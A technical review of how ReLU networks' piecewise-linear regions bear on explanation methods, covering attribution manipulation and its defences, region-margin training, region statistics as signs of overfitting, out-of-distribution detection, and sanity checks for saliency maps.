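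This third test used a second set of networks, trained with constraints that keep the weights sparse and non-negative. The constraints made the networks almost linear. A single region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 training images of boots and bags, and another contained 98 per cent of the coats and pullovers. For most images, the test therefore compared LIME with the coefficients of one logistic regression. As long as an image stays in its region, zeroing some pixels lowers the score by exactly the sum of each pixel's coefficient times its value, which gives OpenBox a large advantage. Zeroing pixels also creates unnatural inputs, such as a coat with black holes in it, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about such tests.

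Chu and colleagues also used OpenBox to explain four misclassified images. In one, a coat has a scattered mosaic pattern that matches the coefficients for "pullover" better than those for "coat". This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether removing the pattern changed the prediction, and they did not apply LIME to the same images.

### Why coefficients jump when predictions don't

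Suppose a hidden unit switches on at a region boundary. Let z be the unit's weighted sum, and let v be the total weight from its output to the network's output through the later layers. The unit adds v·z to the network's output on one side of the boundary and nothing on the other. Since z is zero at the boundary, the prediction is continuous. But where the unit is on, it adds v times the gradient of z to the coefficients. This amount does not shrink as the input approaches the boundary, so the coefficients jump by that amount there.

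In the small two-input network, h1 has an outgoing weight of 2 and its sum has the gradient (1, 1). Switching h1 on adds (2, 2) to the coefficients, which change from (−1, 1) to (1, 3). The decision boundary turns 63 degrees at this switching line.

SmoothGrad replaces the jump with a gradual change. The raw coefficient of x1 is +1 at (0.76, 0.25) and −1 at (0.74, 0.25). With noise of standard deviation 0.1, h1 is on in 53 per cent of the noisy copies of the first point and 47 per cent of those of the second, so the averaged coefficients are about +0.06 and −0.06. These are much more stable than the raw coefficients, but no region of the network has a coefficient of 0.06.

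Integrated gradients is usually continuous too, because the share of the line from the baseline to the input that lies in each region changes gradually as the input moves. It can jump when a boundary passes through the baseline, as x1 = x2 does with a baseline of (0, 0), because a small step across that boundary can move the whole line from one region to another.

### Manipulating an explanation

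In a large network, someone can exploit these bends to change an explanation deliberately. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 imperceptibly. The network predicted the same label, but gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave very different explanations. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes such an attack as moving an image along the decision boundary, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack pushes it across.

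Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new explanation. In one example, a picture of a dog gets the heatmap of a cat. Their method starts with an image x and a target heatmap t, and searches for an altered image x* that minimises

‖h(x*) − t‖² + γ · ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. Gradient descent needs to know how h changes with the image, but inside a linear region the coefficients don't change at all, so the search has nothing to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search:

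softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the closer this function is to ReLU. After the search, they tested the altered image on the original ReLU network.

One study tested an attack on six attribution methods, including the raw gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, using 100 random ImageNet images for each. The manipulated heatmaps closely matched their targets. VGG-16's predicted class never changed, and its output typically moved by about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

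Even exact explanations are vulnerable to this attack, since the raw gradient is one of the six methods. The coefficients for the altered dog picture correctly describe what the network does in a tiny region around that picture, but they give almost no information about the original, which looks the same to a person. The attack is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often explanations change this much between unaltered images.

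Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result with geometry. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns sharply as the input moves along it. For a softplus network, they prove that the change in the gradient's direction between two points on the surface is at most

β · C · d

where d is the distance between the points along the surface and C depends on the weights. The limit grows with β, and a ReLU network corresponds to an infinite β, because its surfaces have kinks. Such a network has no limit of this kind, which allows manipulation without proving that every ReLU network is easy to manipulate.

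A defence follows from the same formula. An analyst can keep the ReLU network for predictions but compute the explanation with softplus and a β of about 1. This restored the original heatmaps of the manipulated images for all six methods, and explanations remained much harder to manipulate even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needed one. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two forms of smoothing are equivalent for a network with a single unit if the noise has a suitable distribution. With either method, the explanation no longer gives the coefficients that the deployed network uses.

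### Training for wider region margins

Another option is to train the network so that each set of coefficients applies over a larger area. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, start from a formula that extends the region margin of the small network to any number of layers. It divides the absolute value of each hidden unit's sum zⱼ by the length of that sum's gradient and takes the smallest result:

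margin = minⱼ |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖

Maximising the margin directly is difficult, because only one unit determines it at any moment and the fraction can grow without limit. Lee and colleagues instead add a penalty to the usual training loss, averaged over the hidden units:

λ · average of [ ‖∇zⱼ‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |zⱼ|) ]

The first part keeps each unit's gradient small. The second pushes each unit's sum to at least 1 away from zero, in either direction. The numbers λ and C set how strongly the penalty acts.

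The penalty needs the gradient of every hidden unit, which normally takes a separate backward pass per unit. Lee and colleagues avoid this by fixing the activation pattern, which makes the network linear. They feed in a vector of zeros and, for each input feature, a vector with a 1 for that feature and 0s elsewhere. The difference between the two results gives every unit's slope for that feature. With a random sample of features, a training step on MNIST took 3.0 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 for ordinary training and 312 for the full penalty with backward passes.

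| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Median region margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 |
| MNIST digits | with penalty | 98% | 0.0092 |
| MNIST digits | stronger penalty | 97% | 0.0297 |
| Speaker identification | ordinary | 98% | 0.00006 |
| Speaker identification | with penalty | 98% | 0.0002 |
| Speaker identification | different penalty settings | 97% | 0.0012 |

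On MNIST, the median margin grew 15-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. The speaker results are less reliable because Lee and colleagues used the test data to choose the penalty settings.

The margins are still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an MNIST image by one grey level moves it by 0.11, more than three times the largest median in the table. A change that nobody would notice can therefore move most images into another region. In the ordinary network, each of the 10,000 test images had its own region. The stronger penalty reduced the number of regions to 8,523, and some of these contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. A wide region can therefore be a bad sign, because the network may no longer distinguish inputs it should treat differently.

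The gains were much smaller for a large network. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. The network had about 270,000 inputs, and calculating the exact margins required too much computation, so they measured how much the gradient changed within a small box around each image. The penalty reduced the median change by about 6 per cent and the largest change they found by 29 per cent. Accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent.

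Lee and colleagues point out that a stable gradient does not make a prediction robust, because the coefficients can be large throughout a wide region. Their penalty is also unsuitable for inspecting an existing network, because applying it requires retraining, which would produce a different network.

### The explanation gap

Smoothing makes heatmaps easier to read but can also hide what the network does. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure both effects on one scale. They treat a smoothed explanation as the exact gradient of a smoother surrogate function. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the network's gradient and the surrogate's, summed over the data. A raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

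Most methods never construct the surrogate explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly. They break each heatmap down into spatial frequencies, where fine speckle is high frequency and broad patches are low, and use the average frequency as a measure of the heatmap's complexity. The estimated gap is the difference between this average and the raw gradient's average.

They compared a convolutional network that uses ReLU with one trained using softplus and a β of 0.9. Both learned Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000, were:

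| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

GradCAM makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. In this table, GradCAM and SmoothGrad gave the simplest heatmaps for the ReLU network and had the largest gaps. Training with softplus roughly halved the frequency of the raw gradient, which made its heatmap simpler without smoothing afterwards.

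This improvement has two drawbacks. To compare networks at similar performance, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at 60 per cent validation accuracy. When they removed this cap, the smoother networks ended up less accurate. A softplus network also has no linear regions, so region maps and region tables can't describe it exactly.

The estimated gap is a weak test of faithfulness, because it compares only how fine-grained two heatmaps are. Shifting or rotating a heatmap doesn't affect the measure, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But the gap would therefore stay at practically zero even if every highlight moved from the animal to the background beside it. The small gap for integrated gradients also doesn't mean that its scores agree with the local coefficients. In the small two-input network, the two methods give x1 opposite signs.

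The differences were smaller for two networks trained on the full ImageNet. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 for ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. GradCAM again had the largest gap for both. The theory that ReLU makes gradients more complex did not hold for transformers trained on Imagenette, where the ReLU version had a slightly lower frequency than one with a smooth activation function (0.239 against 0.248).

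### Pathwise explanations

The local linear model adds up the contributions of all active hidden units, including those that lower the predicted class's score. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, use only some of these units. Starting at the last hidden layer, their algorithm selects the units that most raise the chosen class's score relative to the other classes. It then moves down a layer and repeats the selection for units that feed into those already chosen. The selected units form a path, and multiplying the weights along it gives a linear model for that path.

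Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose first layer computes h1 = ReLU(−x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4). The second layer computes ReLU(h1 − h2 + 2), and the output is that value minus 1. At the input (1, 4), all the units are on and the output is 3, so the network predicts the positive class. The exact local formula is −2·x1 + 5, which does not depend on x2, but the path through h1 gives −x1 + x2, which suggests that x2 supports the positive class.

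They call the exact formula inconsistent because it mixes a unit that supports the class with one that opposes it. The formula does, however, correctly give x2 an effect of zero. A small increase in x2 raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, the two changes cancel, and the output stays at 3. The pathwise explanation shows which inputs feed the supporting units, but its coefficient of +1 for x2 does not measure the effect of changing x2.

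To compare heatmaps, Lim and colleagues used two tests. The insertion test starts with a blank image, adds pixels from the highest score downwards, and measures how quickly the network recovers its prediction. The deletion test removes pixels from the original in the same order. A good heatmap has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Lim and colleagues tested seven methods on three networks, and the table gives insertion followed by deletion for four of the methods:

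| Method | VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-18, same classes | Small network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.822 / 0.255 | 0.580 / 0.210 | 0.518 / 0.198 |
| Gradient × input | 0.883 / 0.215 | 0.689 / 0.180 | 0.742 / 0.142 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 / 0.176 | 0.713 / 0.172 | 0.790 / 0.148 |
| Pathwise | 0.936 / 0.179 | 0.805 / 0.179 | 0.833 / 0.239 |

The pathwise method had the best insertion score of the seven methods on every network. Its deletion scores were close to the best on the two larger networks but clearly worse on CIFAR-10. Its scores also depend on how many layers and units the path may include, and the results table doesn't list the settings used.

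Saliency and gradient × input, in the first two rows, both use the exact local coefficients. They had lower insertion scores than integrated gradients on all three networks. Exact coefficients can still score lower because adding or removing a large share of the pixels takes the image through many regions, and the coefficients at the starting point apply only in the first. Integrated gradients averages over regions between the baseline and the image, which are probably more like the ones the test passes through. Exact coefficients beat integrated gradients only on CIFAR-10 deletion, where gradient × input scored 0.142 and integrated gradients scored 0.148.

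Lim and colleagues also explain why the network labelled an image of a mantis "prison". The path for "prison" highlighted the background, which looks a little like bars. As with OpenBox's four images, they did not change the background to test this explanation.

### Attributions checked against interventions

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed compare attribution scores with the effects of actual changes. They use GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal state as 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any moment. They train two small classifiers, or probes, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. One is linear, and the other is a ReLU network with 32 hidden units and 116 input features. They then score each probe's features with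 SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input.

A feature's real effect was measured by changing its value inside GPT-2 and recording the shift in the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". For the ReLU probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input ranked features similarly, with rank correlations between methods from 0.42 to 0.80 (1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones). Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were lower, at 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient × input, and the 0.20 could be due to chance. None of the three methods reliably predicted whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

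For the linear probe, the plain coefficients predicted the direction of the effect much better than the attribution scores did, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with −0.05. This is probably because each attribution score multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average. These differences nearly cancel over many reviews, so the sign of the averaged score is almost random. The attribution scores were better at predicting the size of the effect, at 0.26 compared with 0.10 for the coefficients.

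Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They tested whether attribution ranked changed features above unchanged ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attribution scored 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word.

These tests use GPT-2's behaviour as the ground truth, but the attribution methods explain a separate probe that classifies only about three-quarters of the reviews correctly. A poor match can come from a misleading explanation or from a probe that uses the features differently from GPT-2. Comparing the attribution scores with changes in the probe's own output would distinguish these causes, and those changes are easy to compute for 32 hidden units.

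## Region statistics as signs of overfitting and instability

A region statistic is a number that describes the linear regions near some data, such as how many there are or how close their boundaries are to the data. If these numbers predicted failures, an analyst could screen networks without reading plots. Sudjianto and colleagues already treat a region that contains only one training row as a sign of overfitting, and Joyce and Verschelde suspect overfitting where their drawings show clusters of tiny regions.

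Studies since 2018 have found several correlations between region statistics and how well networks perform, but they disagree about whether having many regions near the data is good or bad. They also rarely compare region statistics with simpler measures, such as the network's confidence or the size of its gradient.

### Counts, shapes and local complexity

The simplest statistic is the number of regions in a box or on a two-dimensional slice. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, count the regions on a plane through three images of different classes. They also record each region's area, number of edges and eccentricity, which measures how elongated it is. They calculate eccentricity as √(1 − (s/l)²), where s and l are the short and long sides of an upright rectangle drawn around the region. A thin region along one axis scores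 close to 1, but an equally thin region at 45 degrees scores 0, the same as a circle, because the rectangle around it is a square.

The number of edges is even less informative. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that a network's regions have, on average, at most twice as many faces as the network has inputs, whatever its width and depth. On a plane, the faces are edges and the limit is four. The averages that Muthivhi and van Zyl report for very different networks all lie between 3.52 and 3.57.

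Local complexity measures how many switching boundaries pass close to one input. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk proposed it in 2024, and Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, describe the calculation:

1. Choose a radius r and several perpendicular directions, and move the input by r both ways along each direction.
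2. Run all these points through the network, and check whether each hidden unit's sum is positive at some points and negative at others.
3. Count the units that change sign, and add up the counts over all layers.

The local complexity depends on the radius and directions chosen in step 1. In the small two-input network, both switching lines are 0.35 away from the input (1, 0.5). With a radius of 0.4 and directions along the two axes, both units stay on at all four points, so the local complexity is 0. With the same radius and diagonal directions, both units switch off at one of the points, and the local complexity is 2. Averaging over many inputs reduces this effect, but the analyst must still choose the radius. The region margin does not require a radius or directions, but it depends only on the nearest boundary.

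### From theoretical limits to trained networks

Early work on region counts looked for the largest number of regions an architecture could produce. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove that L ReLU layers with n₁, …, n_L units can cut a straight line through the input space into at most (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1) pieces. For three layers of 64 units, the limit is 274,625 pieces.

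Trained networks have far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum. According to Qi and colleagues, Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) showed that the average number of pieces along a line is roughly proportional to the number of hidden units, at least with standard initial weights. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (Qi and Wei, 2023) found that training changes this number little. In three networks with up to 192 hidden units, the count along random lines stayed close to the number of units for all 100 epochs. The theoretical maximum is therefore a poor guide to the function a network has learned.

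According to Muthivhi and van Zyl, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks are robust near their training data, especially with ReLU units and data augmentation. How strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input depends on the size of the coefficients as well as the number of regions. Qi and colleagues report that Patel and Montúfar (2025) measured the density of regions over the whole input distribution and linked it to how networks learn.

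### Random labels

Qi and colleagues tested how the region count responds to a harder task. They scattered points at random in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a network with three layers of 32 units to reproduce the labels. They then counted every region in the square. The averages over five runs were:

| Training points | Before training | After 100 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
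|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 41 |

The region count rises as the network memorises up to 500 points, then falls as the task becomes too hard. Qi and colleagues call this fall "expressivity saturation". With 10,000 points, the network also fails to form a useful decision boundary. Its failure to memorise 10,000 random binary labels is unsurprising because it has only about 2,300 weights and biases.

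These counts cannot predict accuracy on new data. The labels are random, so all six networks should be right about half the time on new points, although their final region counts differ by a factor of 100. The count reflects how well each network fitted its training data. Qi and Wei, who published an earlier version of the experiment, report that accuracy on the training points falls along with the number of regions. Training accuracy is very easy to measure, so the region count adds little as a warning here.

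How far the region count falls also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs in the standard setup, but 962 when Qi and colleagues switched to a simpler optimiser, stochastic gradient descent. They treat both results as collapsed, although 962 is only 16 per cent below the starting count.

In a version with three inputs, whether the region count rose or fell during training depended on the network's size. Training on 10,000 points for 100 epochs raised the count from 868 to 1,281 in a network with three layers of 16 units, but lowered it slightly, from 12,656 to 12,209, in one with three layers of 32.

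### Why many regions can be good or bad

Many small regions can come from memorised noise, but also from an accurate fit to a curve. Suppose a network with one input learns y = x² between 0 and 1 from noise-free data. If it uses 50 equal-width linear pieces that meet the curve at their ends, its error never exceeds 0.0001. The slopes rise from 0.02 to 1.98 in steps of 0.04.

Now suppose the true relation is flat and 51 evenly spaced training points have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A network that connects neighboring points with straight lines also has 50 pieces and zero training error. Its slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, and they change sign at about two-thirds of the joints. On new data, its squared error is about two-thirds higher than that of a flat line.

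Both networks have the same number of regions, of the same size, but they differ in their coefficients, which a region count doesn't measure, and in their error on new data. Measuring how much the coefficients change from one region to the next would distinguish these two networks. However, a target that really is jagged would also look like noise on that measure, so only new data can show whether the detail is real.

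A classifier may have small regions along its decision boundary because the network is accurately following a curve, which takes many short straight segments. If the small regions instead surround individual mislabelled training examples, they are a sign of overfitting.

### Self-supervised networks

Self-supervised methods train a network without labels, usually by altering each image in two ways and teaching the network to give both versions similar features. SimCLR and MoCo also push the features of different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not. Muthivhi and van Zyl compared these four methods with three that use labels. They measured accuracy on a validation set:

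| Method | Uses labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 0.880 | 12,817 | 0.801 | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 0.853 | 7,365 | 0.820 | 41,413 |
| SupCon | yes | 0.856 | 11,349 | 0.807 | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | no | 0.835 | 4,297 | 0.757 | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 0.664 | 8,731 | 0.709 | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 0.792 | 3,653 | 0.752 | 10,731 |
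| BYOL | no | 0.677 | 3,730 | 0.764 | 20,946 |

They conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy, and they count this as an advantage because earlier work linked fewer regions to better robustness and generalisation. The table only partly supports this conclusion. SimCLR comes close to the labelled methods on MNIST with about a third of the classifier's regions. But across all seven networks, accuracy tends to rise with the number of regions (rank correlation 0.61 on MNIST and 0.64 on Fashion-MNIST), though with so few networks either correlation could be due to chance. The pattern does not hold within the self-supervised group, where MoCo has the most regions and the lowest accuracy on both datasets.

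Muthivhi and van Zyl also suggest using the region count as an early warning of representation collapse, in which the network gives nearly the same features to every image. To cause a collapse, they removed a component of SimSiam that normally prevents it. After about 150 training steps, only 5 per cent of the original regions remained. The standard deviation of the features across images, which is the usual measure for detecting collapse, began to decline gradually only at step 400.

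This is the most promising use of region counts in the study, but the comparison may understate how useful the standard deviation is for detecting collapse. The standard deviation never rose above 0.02, whereas healthy, evenly spread features would give about 0.125 if they have 64 dimensions and a length of 1, as the network's size and common practice suggest. A simple threshold on the standard deviation might therefore have flagged the problem from the start. The region count also falls early in successful self-supervised training, so a warning based on it would need a threshold that separates a normal fall from a collapse, and one deliberately broken network is not enough to set that threshold.

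### Training points and the number of faces

Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data have more faces than other regions. They trained networks on California house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and located 10,000 training points in each network's regions. For the two image datasets, they analysed only the last few layers, which take five or ten hidden features as input instead of pixels. In all three cases, the regions with data tended to have more than twice as many faces as there were inputs or features, which is the theoretical limit for the average region.

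Regions that contain data points could have more faces than the average region even if training had no effect, because large regions are more likely to contain a data point and may also have more faces. Suppose a map consists of nine triangles, each with an area of 1, and one hexagon with an area of 9. The average region has 3.3 sides, but half of all randomly placed points fall in the hexagon, so the average point lies in a region with 4.5 sides. A high face count around the data may therefore not be a sign of instability, even though each face leads to a neighbouring region with a different formula. Repeating the measurement with random points, or with an untrained network, would show how much of the difference comes from size.

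The sampling may add to the difference. For the house-price data and CIFAR-10, Gaines and Bi stopped their search after 8 million regions. Because the search spreads outwards from a starting region, these regions are neighbours rather than a random sample. Gaines and Bi leave open why training data lie in such regions and how this relates to the network's behaviour, and they did not test whether the number of faces is linked to errors.

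Gaines and Bi mention a more direct attempt to predict errors by Ji and colleagues (2022), who derived a limit on a network's error from how close the regions of test inputs are to those of training inputs. Ji and colleagues measure the distance between two regions by counting the hidden units that are on in one and off in the other. Gaines and Bi point out that a path between two regions may have to cross the same bent boundary several times, which this distance ignores. They propose counting the crossings on the shortest path instead, but have not tested whether that predicts errors better.

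### Regions that move away from the data

The strongest evidence linking region statistics to failures concerns adversarial attacks, which make small, carefully chosen changes to an input to change the prediction. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* (2024), Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk followed networks long after their test accuracy levelled off. Local complexity around the data fell, rose, and then fell again. During the second fall, which they call region migration, the networks became more robust to attacks. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, this happened in fully connected networks, image classifiers and a small language model.

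Fahradyan and colleagues connect region migration with massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They apply the distance formula behind the region margin to the inputs of a single layer. For a unit with weights (1, 1) and no bias, the input (1, 1) is 1.4 away from the switching boundary. The input (100, 1) is 71 away, so small changes can no longer switch the unit. They prove that a large enough activation keeps an input any chosen distance from every boundary in the layer, if each unit gives the activation enough weight.

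To test the connection, they set the four or six largest activations to zero in three trained models and attacked each model before and after doing so. The attack column shows the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack.

| Model | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 71.9% → 59.4% | 39.8% → 21.9% | 47.6 → 62.0 |
| Small GPT, trained on Shakespeare | 63.5% → 26.0% | 59.4% → 2.0% | 11.7 → 43.1 |
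| Pythia 160M, a language model | 41.2% → 21.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% | 2,483 → 3,256 |

Setting the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero changed very little. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation over training time, because many properties of a network change together during training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the regions. The fall in accuracy shows that removing the largest activations damages the whole model, and a damaged model's predictions may be easier to change for other reasons. Randomly chosen activations are usually much smaller, so removing them is a much weaker test. A better control would reduce accuracy by the same amount while leaving the massive activations in place.

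Fahradyan and colleagues also tracked Pythia 1.4B during training. As massive activations emerged, local complexity fell and the model became more robust to changes in its internal representation of the input text. Pythia uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so sign changes in its units do not mark the borders of exact linear regions. The theory covers fully connected networks with ReLU units and residual connections, but not attention or normalisation layers.

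Adding regions near the data during training does not necessarily do harm. In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) use a penalty that pulls the sums of hidden units towards zero, which brings switching boundaries closer to the training data. Lee and colleagues used a penalty that pushes these sums away from zero to widen region margins. Wei, Qi and Shen's penalty is strongest at the start of training and then fades. It increased the region count on toy data. On ImageNet, it improved early accuracy, while final accuracy stayed similar or rose slightly.

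The ImageNet result may not be caused by the regions. Halving a unit's weights and bias halves its sum but does not move its switching boundary. The penalty can therefore shrink the sums without adding any regions, and smaller sums may help early training in other ways.

| Experiment | More regions went with | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | a better fit | training accuracy |
| Seven training methods | higher accuracy, possibly by chance | validation accuracy |
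| Region migration | less robustness | accuracy under attack on test inputs |
| Region-seeding penalty | better early accuracy, similar final accuracy | accuracy on ImageNet |

The experiments measure different outcomes in different places, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A network needs enough regions to fit its task, but these need not be crowded around the data. During region migration, boundaries move away from the data points. Local complexity falls because it is measured only in a small neighbourhood of each point, but the number of regions on a slice that also passes between the points may stay the same or rise. A region count that does not specify where the regions are therefore cannot serve as a general warning sign.

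### Gradient norm and confidence as rivals

The gradient norm is the Euclidean length of the vector of local coefficients. It takes one backward pass to compute and measures how fast the output can change as the input moves within a region. In the small network, the norm at (1, 0.5) is √10. Dividing the output at that point, 1, by √10 gives 0.32, the distance the input must move to change the decision.

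Local complexity does not detect this change. A radius of 0.33 is too short to reach a switching line, so the local complexity is 0 whatever directions the analyst chooses. But a step of 0.33 against the gradient lowers the output from 1 to −0.04 and reverses the decision. Local complexity can also be high where the output is stable, because neighbouring regions can have nearly identical formulas.

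In their main results, neither Fahradyan and colleagues nor Muthivhi and van Zyl compare their region statistics with the gradient norm or with confidence. A fair comparison would start with a model that predicts errors on new inputs from those two measures alone. Local complexity would be useful if adding it to this model improved predictions for further inputs and for networks trained from different starting weights.

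*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) does include confidence, but for a different task, recognising inputs unlike the training data. In a fully connected network, the method groups training examples with similar activation patterns and records the range of every hidden unit's sum within each group. A new input gets a high anomaly score if many of its values fall outside the ranges of every group in its predicted class. For convolutional networks, the method replaces the exact pattern with summaries of each channel, including the share of image positions where the channel is on.

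The tests used photographs from unfamiliar datasets. "Near" datasets resemble the training data, and "far" ones differ more obviously. The AUC below measures how well the anomaly score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The confidence-based score rises as the network's largest class probability falls.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Confidence | Ranges | Ranges, weighted by class probability |
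|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.833 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 0.760 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

The ranges beat confidence on all four far tests but on only one of the four near tests. The weighted version does better, but it uses the network's class probabilities, so it partly relies on confidence. The main tables do not include the gradient norm. An unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong prediction, and a network can also make mistakes on ordinary images.

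It's also unclear how much of the method's success comes from the regions. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the share of positions where each channel is on, the measurement closest to an activation pattern, alone. On far images for CIFAR-10, it reached an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.925 for the features just before the output layer. On near images for CIFAR-100, it reached only 0.721, compared with 0.796 for those features. For vision transformers, the method uses only the outputs of the last block and no on/off patterns, yet it beat confidence on the near tests by a wide margin, with 0.820 against 0.735 for one model.

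## Tests with deliberately planted faults

In a planted-fault test, researchers break a network on purpose and usually compare its explanations with those of a similar network without the fault. If the two sets look the same, the explanations can't help anyone find the fault. Four studies from 2018 to 2022 used this design on image classifiers. They tested attribution methods and a few other kinds of explanation, but not region maps or coefficient plots.

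### Random weights and random labels

The crudest planted fault destroys what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, working back from the output layer. After each step, they drew new heatmaps for the same images and compared them with the originals. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

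They measured similarity with rank correlations between pixel scores and with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The raw gradient and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, which produces crisp outlines. An edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

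The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After several blocks of layers had random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute scores still resembled the originals. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so an MNIST digit on a background of zeros still looks like a digit when the gradient is pure noise.

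### Replies to the sanity checks

Several replies argue that a method can fail these checks for reasons other than insensitivity to the network, such as how the comparison treats signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by the input and found that every method that doesn't modify the gradient responded to random weights, as did DeepLIFT and its SHAP version. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed gradient × input, and the new version responded much more strongly than the original.

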